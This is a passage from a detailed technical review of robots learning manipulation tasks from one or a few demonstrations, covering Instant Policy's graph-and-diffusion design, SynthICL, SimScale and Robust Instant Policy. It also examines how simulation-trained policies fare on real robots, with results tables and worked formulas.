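Success on unseen RLBench tasks rose with training and then levelled off. Enlarging the network from 69 million to 117 million weights raised that level considerably, but enlarging it to 178 million barely changed it. Vosylius and Johns describe these as qualitative observations and don't give success rates for each size. If they are right, the largest network was still improving at pseudo-tasks after it had stopped improving at RLBench tasks. They conclude that the data needed to be more diverse and more like real tasks.

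Qian and colleagues trained SynthICL on between 3,000 and 100,000 trajectories and found that success on 12 RLBench tasks increased with the amount of data, reaching 75% at 100,000. But this maximum is far below Instant Policy's 700,000 trajectories, so it is unclear from these results whether the improved generator avoids the plateau.

The variety of training examples seems to matter more than their number. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the total at 10,000 drawing demonstrations. It used BPP, another system that learns from demonstrations in its context.

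| Number of tasks | Demonstrations of each | Average drawing error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9.5 pixels |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.1 pixels |
| 2,000 | 5 | 3.4 pixels |

Drawing is much simpler than handling objects, but the result supports using pseudo-demonstrations, because a generator can invent a new task as easily as it can repeat an old one. The plateau in Instant Policy suggests that the new tasks must also differ in ways that matter for real work.

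Machenta plans to spend part of its $40 million on a larger model. A much larger version of Instant Policy trained on the same data would probably perform only slightly better, so the data generator is at least as important for Machenta as the size of the network.

### Generating demonstrations of real tasks

Most other groups generate trajectories that do perform a useful task, and check each one in a physics simulator. A common method, used in *DREAM* (2026), is to create many variations of a few good demonstrations. Planning software first produces the demonstrations, which are divided into stages such as grasping and placing. For each new trial, the system moves the objects, picks the demonstration whose object was in the most similar pose, shifts and rotates its movements to fit the object's new pose, and joins the stages with simple connecting motions. It keeps only the trials that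 complete the task, then discards any in which the robot knocked over other objects, bumped the target before grasping it, dragged it along a surface, or moved a joint too fast.

This method varies where the objects are, but a demonstration with one mug may not work with a mug of another shape. *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AI agents. For a task like hanging a mug on a mug tree, one agent looks at pictures of mugs on the internet and writes a program that produces virtual mugs, with settings such as body height, base width and handle shape. A second agent checks that the program covers the common designs. A third checks that the mugs would work in a simulator, for instance that each handle forms a closed loop so the mug can hang. A person then performs the task once in simulation by teleoperation. Agents adapt this demonstration to each new mug, and other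 software varies the starting positions and keeps the attempts that succeed.

Dai and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two-armed robots, using real objects that hadn't been used to create the training data. The other two tasks were placing a pot on a cooktop and putting a charger in a drawer. With 10 virtual objects and 1,000 trajectories per task, performance averaged 57.6%. With 160 objects and 16,000 trajectories, it was above 96% on all three tasks. Both sets had 100 trajectories per object, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from more shapes and how much from more data.

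SimScale had little room left to improve after training on 16,000 trajectories per task, whereas Instant Policy levelled off with hundreds of thousands in total. But each SimScale policy does only one task, so a thousand tasks would take 16 million trajectories and a thousand human demonstrations. A customer with a new job would also have to wait while the system generated the data and trained on it.

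Physics helps with some jobs that random waypoints represent badly. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) covers screw fastening, assembly and gear removal, with policies trained on just 3,000 synthetic episodes. *MoMaGen* (2025) generates demonstrations for two-armed robots that drive around, including 1,000 for tidying a table. In both cases, the developers chose the tasks beforehand.

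A developer could also combine the two approaches. Sixteen thousand trajectories of hanging up mugs are consistent with one another, so the developer could put some in the context and train a network to predict another, as with pseudo-demonstrations. Vosylius and Johns did this on a small scale with the RLBench demonstrations, and it gave them their largest reported gain from a change in the data. Machenta could do the same with thousands of physically checked tasks and still truthfully say that all its data came from simulation. However, each trajectory would take more work to produce, and people or software would have to come up with the tasks.

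Other projects also automate the surroundings. *MolmoB0T* (2026) generates whole environments, with objects to pick up and doors to open, and its dataset contains 1.8 million trajectories. Its policies worked in unfamiliar real places without any real-world training data. MIT News' *AI builds virtual homes where robots learn from their mistakes* reports that SceneSmith, from MIT and Toyota Research Institute, has produced over 1,300 environments for robots to practise in. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses generated scenes both to train policies and to predict how well existing policies will perform on a real robot. A virtual kitchen has clutter and obstacles that two ShapeNet objects on a bare surface lack, but it doesn't by itself supply new tasks.

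Johns's lab has also tried to do without a large dataset. In *ZeroBot*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2026) write that generating diverse, realistic scenes is challenging. Their robot instead builds a simulation of the one object in front of it and practises there until it can move the object into a given pose. It needs no demonstration or earlier policy training, and developers don't have to predict what the object will be. The user has to wait a few minutes while the robot practises, the kind of delay Machenta wants to remove.

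## How the model turns one demonstration into movements

Training on pseudo-demonstrations gives a network practice in following examples, but not in the particular job a user wants done. The founders' paper on Instant Policy is their clearest published explanation of how the network can do that job anyway. Whether Machenta's current model still uses this design is unconfirmed. There is some reason to doubt it, because SynthICL, which Johns's lab published in 2026, dropped two of Instant Policy's main parts.

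### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a user wants a robot to put a kettle on a stove, one of the tasks that Vosylius and Johns tried. The user takes hold of the arm and moves it through the job twice, with the kettle in a new place the second time. Then the user moves the kettle again and lets the robot try. The network now repeatedly receives four inputs:

- a point cloud of the kettle and the stove, with 2,048 points, after separate software has removed the table, the robot and everything else in view
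- the position and orientation of the gripper
- whether the gripper is open or closed
- the two demonstrations, each cut down to 10 moments.

A program chooses the 10 moments. It keeps the first and the last, every moment when the gripper opened or closed, and the moments when the gripper slowed down, because these usually mark a new stage of the task. If that gives fewer than 10, it adds some from in between.

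The model outputs a series of eight small gripper movements, each with a command to open or close the fingers. Each movement is at most 1 centimetre long and turns the gripper by at most 3 degrees, so one prediction covers no more than 8 centimetres. The robot therefore has to look and predict again many times on its way to the stove, and it can correct its course each time.

The network learns a conditional probability distribution:

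$$p\left(a_t, \dots, a_{t+7} \mid o_t, D_1, D_2\right), \qquad D_j = \{(o_{ij}, a_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{10}$$

Here $a_t, \dots, a_{t+7}$ are the eight movements, starting at the present moment $t$, and $o_t$ is what the robot observes now (the first three inputs). $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the demonstrations. Within demonstration $j$, $o_{ij}$ is the observation at the $i$th saved moment and $a_{ij}$ is the action that followed it. The vertical bar means "given", so the formula describes how likely each series of movements is, given the current observation and the two demonstrations.

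A distribution is more useful here than a single best guess. If there are two good routes to the handle, the robot can pick one at random and follow it, instead of averaging them into a path that hits the kettle.

### A graph of past, present and future

Before predicting anything, Instant Policy arranges its inputs as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. It represents each moment with 22 nodes. Sixteen are on the surfaces of the objects, and each has a position and a list of 512 numbers describing the shape of the surface around it. A separate network produces these lists. Vosylius and Johns trained it beforehand on ShapeNet objects to judge, from such a list, whether a given point was on the object's surface. The other six are fixed points on the gripper and also record whether it is open.

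The graph has 638 nodes and covers 29 moments: 20 saved from the demonstrations, the present moment, and eight imagined future ones. In each imagined moment, the gripper is where a proposed movement would put it, with the kettle and the stove around it.

The edges determine which nodes can influence which others.

| Edge | What it conveys |
|---|---|
| Object to gripper, at the same moment | Where the gripper is relative to the kettle |
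| Gripper to gripper, within a demonstration | How the user moved the arm |
| Every demonstrated gripper to the present one | What the user did in similar situations |
| Present gripper to imagined grippers | How far each proposed movement would go |

Each edge holds only the relative position of its two nodes, and nothing in the graph records where the kettle is in the room. If somebody shifts the kettle and the gripper together, the graph stays the same, which helps the network reuse a demonstration in a new place.

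The network then updates each node using the nodes that have edges leading to it:

$$F_i' = W_1F_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\left(W_2F_j + W_3e_{ij}\right)$$

$F_i$ is the list of numbers at node $i$, $F_j$ is the list at a neighbouring node, and $e_{ij}$ encodes their relative position. Training sets the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$. The weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1, determine how much each neighbour counts, and the network recalculates them for every scene. This weighting is the attention mechanism that language models use, restricted to the edges of the graph. When Vosylius and Johns plotted the weights for a task in which the robot puts a phone on its base, they found that the weights were concentrated on the part of the demonstration that matched the current stage.

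Three smaller networks do this in sequence. The first passes information from the objects to the gripper nodes, the second from the demonstrations to the present gripper, and the third from the present gripper to the imagined ones. Everything the robot uses from the demonstrations therefore has to pass through the present gripper's six nodes.

This structure seems to matter a great deal. When Vosylius and Johns joined every node to every other, making about 200,000 pairs, the system did poorly even on simple tasks, though attention could in theory learn to ignore the useless pairs. The system also did much worse with a single large network in place of the three. Without the separate training on object shapes, it didn't work at all.

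### Removing noise from a movement

Instant Policy first places the imagined grippers at random, then corrects their placement by diffusion. This method is best known from image generators, which start with random pixels and remove the noise in steps until a picture is left.

In training, the correct movements are known from the pseudo-demonstration. The software adds random noise to them, builds the graph with the grippers in the resulting wrong places, and has the network predict how each gripper point must move to get back to the right one. For a single number, such as how far to the right the gripper should go, the noisy version at level $k$ is

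$$a^k = \sqrt{\alpha_k}\,a^0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$$

where $a^0$ is the correct value, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes for each level. Near 1, the movement is almost clean. Near 0, it is almost pure noise.

When the robot is working, nobody knows the correct movement. The network looks at the noisy grippers, the present scene and the demonstrations, and predicts the clean position of each gripper point. The software then moves the point part of the way there:

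$$p^{k-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{k-1}}\,\hat p^{\,0} + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{k-1}}{1-\alpha_k}}\left(p^k - \sqrt{\alpha_k}\,\hat p^{\,0}\right)$$

Here $p^k$ is the point's noisy position, $\hat p^{\,0}$ is the predicted clean one, and $p^{k-1}$ is the new, less noisy position.

In a one-dimensional example, $\alpha_k = 0.25$ and $\alpha_{k-1} = 0.64$, so their square roots are 0.5 and 0.8. The noisy position is 0.90 and the predicted clean position is 0.20.

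1. The bracket is what remains of the noise: $0.90 - 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.80$.
2. The fraction shrinks it: $\sqrt{0.36/0.75} \approx 0.69$, and $0.69 \times 0.80 \approx 0.55$.
3. The first term is the predicted signal at the new level: $0.8 \times 0.20 = 0.16$.
4. The sum is about 0.71.

So the point moves from 0.90 to 0.71, although the network's estimate was 0.20. It moves only part of the way because an estimate made from a badly placed gripper is rough. From 0.71, the network makes a new estimate, which should be better. At the last step $\alpha$ is 1, so the noise term disappears and the point lands exactly on the final estimate.

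### From six moved points to one gripper motion

The network predicts a correction for each of the six gripper points separately, and the six corrections rarely agree perfectly. Taken literally, they would bend the gripper. The software therefore looks for the one rigid motion, a shift plus a turn, that brings the old points as close as possible to the new ones:

$$T = \arg\min_{T}\ \sum_{i=1}^{6}\left\lVert p_i^{k-1} - T\,p_i^{k}\right\rVert^2$$

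This has an exact solution. The software finds the centre of each set of six points and subtracts it, leaving only the turn to calculate. A standard matrix operation called singular value decomposition gives the best turn, and the software then calculates the shift that moves the turned old centre onto the new one. The gripper keeps its shape because all six points turn and shift together. One bad prediction also does limited harm. If the model predicts that five of the points will move 1 millimetre to the right and the sixth will move 1.6, the centre of the gripper moves 1.1.

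The software applies this motion to the proposed movement, rebuilds the graph with the gripper in its new place, and starts the next round. It uses the same denoising formula for the open-or-close command, which needs no alignment because it is a single number.

Vosylius and Johns also have the network predict the shift and the turn separately. If it predicted only the total displacement of each point, a large shift could obscure a small turn, and the gripper might arrive above the kettle's handle at the wrong angle.

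### Results in simulation

Vosylius and Johns ran Instant Policy 100 times on each of 24 RLBench tasks, with the objects in new positions every time. They compared it with three other ways of using demonstrations in context. BC-Z compresses the demonstration into one list of numbers, Vid2Robot uses attention to extract the relevant parts, and a GPT-2-style model treats everything as one long sequence and predicts what comes next.

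The researchers rebuilt all three systems with the same point clouds and shape encoder as Instant Policy and about as many weights, and trained them on the same pseudo-demonstrations. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the network's design, but it doesn't test the original systems, and BC-Z and Vid2Robot lost the parts that depend on language labels.

| Training data | Tasks tested | Instant Policy | Other three |
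|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-demonstrations only | All 24 | 71% | 34% to 38% |
| With demonstrations of 12 RLBench tasks added | Those 12 | 97% | 59% to 65% |
| With demonstrations of 12 RLBench tasks added | The other 12 | 82% | 31% to 43% |

With the same data, the graph and the diffusion process roughly doubled the success rate, so a good data generator isn't enough if the network can't use the demonstration.

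Success rates varied widely by task. With pseudo-demonstrations alone, Instant Policy closed a microwave and lifted a lid every time, but opened the microwave on only 23% of attempts and put an umbrella in a rack on 31%. Both of the harder tasks need great precision, and in the simulator the handle sometimes slipped out of the gripper or the umbrella flew off on contact. At least one of the rebuilt rivals did better on five of the 24 tasks. The clearest case was pushing a button, where Instant Policy succeeded on 60% of attempts and the others on 75% to 85%. RLBench ends this task as soon as the button is down, so every demonstration finishes with the gripper almost at its goal. Instant Policy had learned in training to stop moving at the end of a task, and it often stopped just short of the button's pressed position.

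Vosylius and Johns also changed one thing at a time and measured the effect on average success.

| Change to the standard model | Change in success (%) |
|---|---|
| Predict movements directly, without diffusion | −29 |
| One denoising step | −16 |
| Two denoising steps | −2 |
| Don't separate the shift from the turn | −15 |
| Predict one movement at a time | −52 |
| Predict 16 movements at a time | −4 |
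| Cut each demonstration to 5 moments | −26 |
| Keep only the final moment | −71 |
| One demonstration | −12 |
| Three demonstrations | +2 |

The paper doesn't say whether these are percentage points. If they are, the robot never succeeded when shown only the final moment of the demonstration, since the standard model's average was 71%. Either way, a picture of the finished job is much less useful to the robot than seeing how to do it. Two denoising steps worked nearly as well as four or eight, which is useful on a real robot because every step takes time.

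The result for one demonstration is the most relevant to Machenta. Instant Policy can work from a single demonstration, but its standard setting is two, and it performed noticeably worse with one even when the objects were the same. Vosylius and Johns think that two are enough to show which parts of a movement belong to the task when only the positions change. A single demonstration doesn't show whether the gripper went high over the stove for a reason or by accident.

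### Results on a real robot

Vosylius and Johns ran the real-world tests on a Sawyer arm with a two-fingered gripper and two depth cameras. They tried each method 10 times on each of 16 everyday tasks. Before these tests, they trained the network further on only five real-world demonstrations from five other tasks, to help it cope with noisy point clouds.

Instant Policy succeeded on 142 of 160 attempts, or 89%, while the rebuilt rivals succeeded on between 34% and 41%. It never failed on half of the tasks, including the kettle and the stove, stacking bowls and opening a cash register. It did worse at flipping a bottle and hanging a cable, succeeding 7 times out of 10 on each. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate on any one task precisely. The overall rate is more reliable, though it covers tasks that the researchers chose and objects that had already appeared in the demonstrations.

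As a first test of whether a robot learns from its context, Huang and colleagues propose changing only the demonstration and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes appropriately. Two of the 16 tasks come close to this, one requiring the robot to turn a tap to the right and the other to the left. Instant Policy succeeded in all 10 attempts at each task with the same weights, while no other method succeeded more than 5 times in either direction. Unless the tap's starting position showed which way to turn it, the direction can only have come from the demonstrations.

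### Objects of a different shape

A user who demonstrates a task with one mug will soon want the robot to handle another. Vosylius and Johns tested whether demonstrations carry over to new objects in four tasks. They gave demonstrations with up to four different sets of objects, then tested the robot on two sets it had never seen. The figures are successes out of 10.

| Demonstrations | Open a box | Fold in half | Mug on plate | Unplug a charger | Average |
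|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 85% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 90% |

The network wasn't trained to combine examples with different objects, because all the pseudo-demonstrations in a set used the same ones. The improvement from 40% to 90% is therefore impressive. It probably arises because demonstrations with different boxes show what the boxes have in common, such as a lid that the gripper has to get under. With one demonstration, the robot sometimes copied the movement without achieving anything. Vosylius and Johns admit that placing the mug often worked because a plate is a large target, not because the robot had adapted to the new mug.

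After a single demonstration, Instant Policy often succeeded when the object stayed the same, but its success rate was 40% when the object had a new shape. The second result is more relevant to Machenta. A company that packs many kinds of product would have needed to give Instant Policy three or four demonstrations. Machenta's model may do much better.

### Showing the task by hand or describing it

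Moving a robot's arm through a job is slower and more awkward than doing it by hand. Instant Policy removes the robot from the point cloud and represents the gripper by its pose and whether it is open, so in principle a human hand can take the gripper's place in the demonstration. Vosylius and Johns used software that finds the joints of a hand in an image. They treated the midpoint between thumb and index finger as the gripper's position and used a point on the palm to work out its orientation.

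On simple tasks such as picking something up and placing it elsewhere, the robot did about as well as after an ordinary demonstration. On more complex tasks, this rough translation sometimes made the robot miss the place to grasp or close the gripper too early. Vosylius and Johns give no success rates for this experiment, so it shows only that the approach can work. Still, it means that teaching Machenta's robot with bare hands wouldn't be entirely new.

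Vosylius and Johns also replaced the demonstration with words. All the information from the demonstrations passes through the six nodes of the present gripper, so a new network only has to fill in those nodes from a sentence and the current scene. The last of the three networks can then produce the movements with its weights unchanged. They trained the new network on labelled RLBench trajectories and on recordings from their own experiments.

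The robot completed some tasks from a description alone, though again no success rates were published. At other times it made a suitable movement in the wrong place, such as a push that missed the part it was meant to move. This is probably because the nodes describe only shapes, so the network has little information about a box to connect with the word "lid".

### Where Instant Policy fails

On the real robot, the most common cause of failure was the software that separates the objects from everything else. When the arm blocked the camera's view, the software lost track of the object or included part of the table or the robot in the point cloud. The network then made movements unrelated to the task. The software also ran during the demonstrations, so a mistake there could spoil every later attempt.

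The quality of the demonstration mattered nearly as much. If the user hesitated or wandered, the examples contained conflicting information, and the robot stalled or moved back and forth. Choosing the wrong 10 moments could have a similar effect. A new user in a factory may give a less smooth and purposeful demonstration than an experienced researcher usually would, so the published success rates may be somewhat higher than ordinary users would get.

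Vosylius and Johns list several other limitations. Point clouds have no colour, so the network can't distinguish a red cup from a blue one of the same shape. It controls only the gripper and leaves the rest of the arm to other software, so an elbow could hit something the network didn't account for. They also mention weaknesses from the training data, such as the lack of obstacles, long tasks and realistic contact. They expect better pseudo-demonstrations and extra inputs for force, appearance and past observations to fix much of this. The results of extra training with demonstrations from RLBench itself only partly support that expectation. The training raised success on almost every task that had room to improve, but the robot still switched the lamp on in only 41% of attempts, compared with 42% before.

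### SynthICL replaces the point clouds

Qian and colleagues built SynthICL, the direct successor from Johns's lab, to work without depth cameras or real-world training. It uses colour images from three cameras and has no graph. The demonstration is up to six sets of images taken at key moments, with no record of the gripper's movements. The network compares the current images with those from the demonstration and predicts the next eight movements.

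Instead of diffusion, SynthICL uses flow matching, a close relative in which the path from noise to answer is a straight line in training:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

Here $x_0$ is random noise, $x_1$ is the correct series of movements, and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the correct movements, $x_1 - x_0$. With the positions from the earlier example, the noise is 0.90 and the correct value is 0.20, so the direction is −0.70. SynthICL takes 10 steps, so each step would lower the value by 0.07 if the network predicted perfectly. *ContextFlow* (2026), from the Saudi university KAUST, also uses flow matching for in-context learning. *RADAR* (2026) keeps Instant Policy's graph and diffusion, and uses them to carry out tasks while it collects robot data.

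During training, SynthICL also generates images of what the cameras will see at the next waypoint, such as the gripper closed around the handle. The robot doesn't use these images when it performs a task, but learning to produce them seems to teach the network which part of the task comes next. Without this part of the training, success on real tasks fell from 79% to 65%.

Qian and colleagues tested both systems on 16 real tasks, with one demonstration and 20 attempts per task. SynthICL succeeded on 79.1% of attempts and Instant Policy on 72.5%. Nearly all of the difference comes from two tasks in which the robot had to stack cups or bowls of the same shape but different colours.

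| Tasks | SynthICL | Instant Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups and bowls | 38 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| The other 14 tasks | 215 of 280 | 213 of 280 |

Colour fixed the problem it was supposed to fix, but otherwise the two systems performed about equally. Both placed a scanner on its base in only 7 of 20 attempts, and Instant Policy was better at opening a cash register, with 15 successes to SynthICL's 11. SynthICL's results are still useful because it achieved them with cheaper cameras, no careful calibration and no real demonstrations in its training. However, it still depends on segmentation, the most common point of failure in the older system.

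These figures are the closest published match to Machenta's claim of one demonstration and no further training. They suggest a 70% to 80% success rate on short tasks with familiar objects. The 89% in the original paper came from a setup designed around two demonstrations. The robots and tasks also differed, so having one fewer demonstration doesn't fully explain the fall from 89% to 72.5%.

Qian and colleagues point out that demonstrations are easier for users to provide because SynthICL doesn't need the movements from them. In their experiments, though, software picked the key moments based on when the gripper slowed down, opened or closed, and one of the cameras was on the robot's wrist. A person packing a box by hand would supply neither the gripper data nor the view from the robot's wrist, so the experiments don't show that SynthICL can learn from watching people.

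Structuring the network's comparisons also helped. When every part of every image could attend to every other, the network scored 63% on simulated tasks. Qian and colleagues raised this to 75% by having it first compare the parts within one moment, then follow each part through time. Instant Policy's fully connected graph had failed in a similar way.

### Robust Instant Policy and language models

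Despite its name, Robust Instant Policy is based on Keypoint Action Tokens (KAT) rather than Vosylius and Johns's system. KAT, an earlier method from Johns's lab, uses an ordinary language model as the policy. It finds a few matching points on the objects in each image, writes their coordinates and the gripper's path as text, and has the model continue the pattern for a new scene. KAT needs no robot training, but the model sometimes produces a path that has little to do with the demonstrations.

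*Robust Instant Policy* (Oh, Salcedo-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) dealt with these bad paths by having GPT-4o propose five paths for each attempt and combining them by fitting a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with thick tails. Such a curve allows for occasional extreme values, so one bad proposal barely moves its centre. If four proposals end about 30 centimetres along the table and the fifth ends at 16, the combined path still ends at about 30. A plain average would end near 27, and the gripper would miss.

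They tested this on five simulated and five real tasks, with 10 demonstrations of each.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, trained on the 10 demonstrations | 50% |
| KAT | 54% |
| Five proposals, plain bell curve | 64% |
| Robust Instant Policy | 80% |

The gain over KAT is large, although most results come from 10 attempts per task. It was larger on the real tasks, where success rose from 42% to 76%, than in simulation. Two proposals were no better than one, because there is no way to tell which of the two is wrong, and more than five brought no further improvement. Oh and colleagues also found that success on grasping tasks rose from 52% to 74% when they always kept the moments at which the gripper opened or closed. Instant Policy also keeps these moments when it shortens a demonstration.

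Oh and colleagues say that their model can't represent demonstrations that take two different good routes. Diffusion was meant to avoid this weakness. Their robot also works open-loop, like MT3's replay. It plans its whole movement from one picture taken at the start, because language models are too slow to steer an arm while it moves.

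## What happens when a simulation-trained model runs a real robot

Real cameras and motors don't behave exactly like simulated ones. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often lump together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. It produces the sim-to-real gap in the performance of a policy $\pi$:

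$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

$J$ is the policy's average score, such as its success rate. A simulator can be badly wrong about a mug's weight without affecting the gap between simulated and real scores, if the policy handles heavy and light mugs the same way. Developers can therefore narrow the gap by making the simulator more accurate or the policy less sensitive to its errors.

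### Where the errors come from

**Appearance.** Rendered images often lack lens flare, distortion and the clutter of a real room. A network that has only seen clean renderings may not recognise a glossy kettle next to a window. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings $\xi$ during training so that the policy has to work with all of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[L_\xi(\theta)\right]$$

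Here $L_\xi(\theta)$ is the training error under one choice of settings, and $p(\xi)$ is the range the developer chose. For the SimScale policies, Dai and colleagues drew from 43 surface materials and 210 lighting environments, and varied the light from orange to bluish. They changed all of these every 30 control steps, so a mug's texture could change several times in one trajectory and the network can't rely on colour or texture to find the mug.

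**Depth-sensor noise.** A depth camera measures shape, so wallpaper and lighting matter less. Aljalbout and colleagues write that depth images and point clouds give a smaller reality gap than colour images. But simulated depth is usually too perfect. Real sensors leave holes at the edges of objects, and their errors vary with distance and surface. If part of a kettle's handle is missing from the point cloud, the gripper may close beside it. Developers can add these flaws to the simulated data, or train on some real recordings.

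**Segmentation.** A simulator labels exactly which points belong to the kettle. On a real robot, separate software has to identify those points, and its mistakes can cause errors in the robot's actions. Extra cameras and better tracking software help, as does training on imperfect segmentations.

**Contact and friction.** A plug entering a socket can stick, slide or lose contact from one moment to the next. Simulators approximate this with a few contact points and a simplified rule for friction, because a full calculation would be too slow. If a simulated mug is less slippery than the real one, the policy may learn a grip that lets the real one fall. Domain randomisation can expose the policy to a range of friction values, but it can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, describes contact and friction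 errors as harder to eliminate than errors in the robot's geometry or calibration, which careful measurement can often reduce.

Most robot simulators model objects as rigid, so a policy trained in one may behave unexpectedly when a real robot handles cloth or a bending cable. One remedy is to train a second network on the difference between the simulator's predictions and what really happened, then use it to correct the simulator. For cloth, this requires recordings of real cloth.

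Real motors respond late, their gears have some slack, and the robot's built-in controller may alter the commands it receives. A gripper that moves at 10 centimetres a second and responds a tenth of a second late will be a centimetre behind where it would be in a simulation with no delay. That is twice the half-centimetre precision that Johns gave for his lab's methods.

To find errors of this last kind, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulated robot and the real one and comparing the responses. Aljalbout and colleagues give a formula for the difference over $T$ moments:

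$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert^2$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the robot, such as its joint angles. Dai and colleagues calibrated their simulator in a similar way. They first weighed the parts of the arm, because the manufacturer's figures were partly wrong. Then they made all six joints of a real arm swing back and forth for 12 seconds, at increasing speed, and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the two arms moved alike.

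*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, describes how small errors compound once the policy is running. Behavioural cloning has the same problem, but with simulation training the first error can come from the simulator, even if the policy learned its task there perfectly.

Success in simulation can also mislead when the physics has no obvious flaw. To compare with SimScale, Dai and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write programs for the same tasks. The programs succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies trained on the resulting trajectories failed almost completely on the real robot. The programs paused and changed speed unnaturally, and often handled objects out of the wrist camera's view. SimScale's own trajectories followed the pace of a human demonstration and transferred well.

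### Which errors Instant Policy avoids

Vosylius and Johns designed Instant Policy around point clouds and small gripper movements, which removes some of these problems and leaves others.

| Source of error | Effect on Instant Policy |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Mostly avoided, because the network receives no colour or texture |
| Depth-sensor noise | Remains |
| Segmentation | Remains, and caused the most failures on the real robot |
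| Contact and friction | Partly avoided, because the user demonstrates a grasp that works |
| Soft materials | Remains, because the training objects were rigid |
| Motor delay | Partly avoided, because the robot's own controller runs the motors |

"Move 1 centimetre forward" means the same in simulation as on a real arm, whereas the effect of a motor command depends on the motor's gears and friction. If the real gripper moves only 8 millimetres, the network makes its next prediction from the gripper's actual position. This works well for a kettle standing still on a bench, but is less useful when a plug jams, because the network can't sense force.

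The network avoids errors of appearance partly because the segmentation software can make them instead, since it still has to find the kettle in an ordinary image. Segmenting objects as the robot runs also takes time, so Vosylius and Johns recorded only 10 observations a second on the real robot, compared with 25 in simulation. *Point Bridge* (2026), which also converts scenes into 3D points before giving them to the policy, reports a similar slowdown. Its policies ran 5 times a second when they used software to estimate depth, compared with 15 for policies that used images directly.

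Instant Policy succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation, but the tasks were different and the real-robot version had some extra training on real demonstrations. The published results therefore don't show the size of its sim-to-real gap. Measuring it would require testing one version on matched tasks in both settings.

### Training on rendered images

Johns's "single pixel" remark, which Dina relays, may mean that Machenta's model uses colour images, though depth images also have pixels and he may have been speaking loosely. If the model does use colour images, it should share SynthICL's advantages over Instant Policy. But lighting, reflections and backgrounds would then directly affect the policy, and the quality of the renderings would matter much more.

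Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Zero-HLM*, using a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot had to walk to a table, pick up a banana and place it in a basket. They rendered 100 simulated demonstrations twice, once with ordinary 3D models and once with a background reconstructed from smartphone photos of the real room. The robot made 20 attempts with each version and succeeded as follows:

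| Stage | Ordinary 3D models | Reconstructed from photos |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the table | 18 | 20 |
| Pick up the banana | 3 | 10 |
| Place it in the basket | 3 | 7 |

Walking barely suffered from the cruder images, but picking up the banana did, probably because it takes much more precise vision.

A smaller test separated the effect of the images from that of the movements. Yang and colleagues trained a policy on 25 real demonstrations from one part of the table and 25 simulated ones from another. It picked and placed the banana on 6 of 10 attempts. They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the rendered images with real ones, keeping the recorded actions the same. A policy trained on this version succeeded on all 10 attempts. This suggests that the simulated movements were good enough and the rendered images were the problem, though 10 attempts is a small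 sample.

Johns's standard would rule out the photo-based renderings because they contain real pixels. Like SynthICL, the "simulation-only" policies in SimScale and MolmoB0T relied on vision networks already trained on large collections of images. These projects show that a robot can be trained without real demonstrations, but not that it can be trained without real images. The lab's earlier DOME system comes closer to showing the latter because its networks learned only from simulated images, although they performed a much simpler task than a full policy does.

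An in-context model may also have an advantage over ordinary policies here, because the user's demonstration and the live view come from the same real camera under similar lighting. The network has to match one real image with another, so a reflection absent from the training data might do little harm if it appears in both. No published experiment seems to have isolated this effect.

### Evidence for training only in simulation

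In one of the most direct comparisons, Yang and colleagues trained the same model on different data and ran it 20 times on each task. Besides the banana task, the G1 had to squat to pick up a hat and place it on a cabinet, and to carry a basket with both hands while closing a cabinet door with its foot.

| Training data for each task | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 28 (46.7%) |
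| 100 simulated | 26 (43.3%) |
| 800 simulated | 40 (66.7%) |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 28 (46.7%) |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 (53.3%) |

The simulated demonstrations were about as useful as an equal number of real ones, and the simulated set was much larger. Adding real data to the 800 simulated demonstrations seemed to reduce success, though a difference of 8 in 60 attempts could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of data were hard to combine because their images looked different.

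Simulation helped more when the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the locations or the objects. Over 100 attempts, the robot succeeded 69% of the time with simulated training that covered the new arrangements and 23% with the 100 real demonstrations, which didn't cover them. More real demonstrations in the new places would presumably have narrowed this difference, but a person would have had to record them. "Simulation-only" describes just the task training, because NVIDIA had already trained the general robot model used, GR00T N1.7, on other data.

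Dai and colleagues found a similar advantage in over 5,000 real rollouts, with 100 for each policy on each task. Policies trained on SimScale's data scored 30% higher on average than policies trained on 60 real demonstrations per task. With GR00T N1.6 as the policy, the lead was 24%. The SimScale policies did better even on objects the other policies had seen in their real demonstrations. The experiment compares a large, cheap simulated dataset with a small, expensive real one, so it doesn't show that a simulated trajectory is worth more than a real one.

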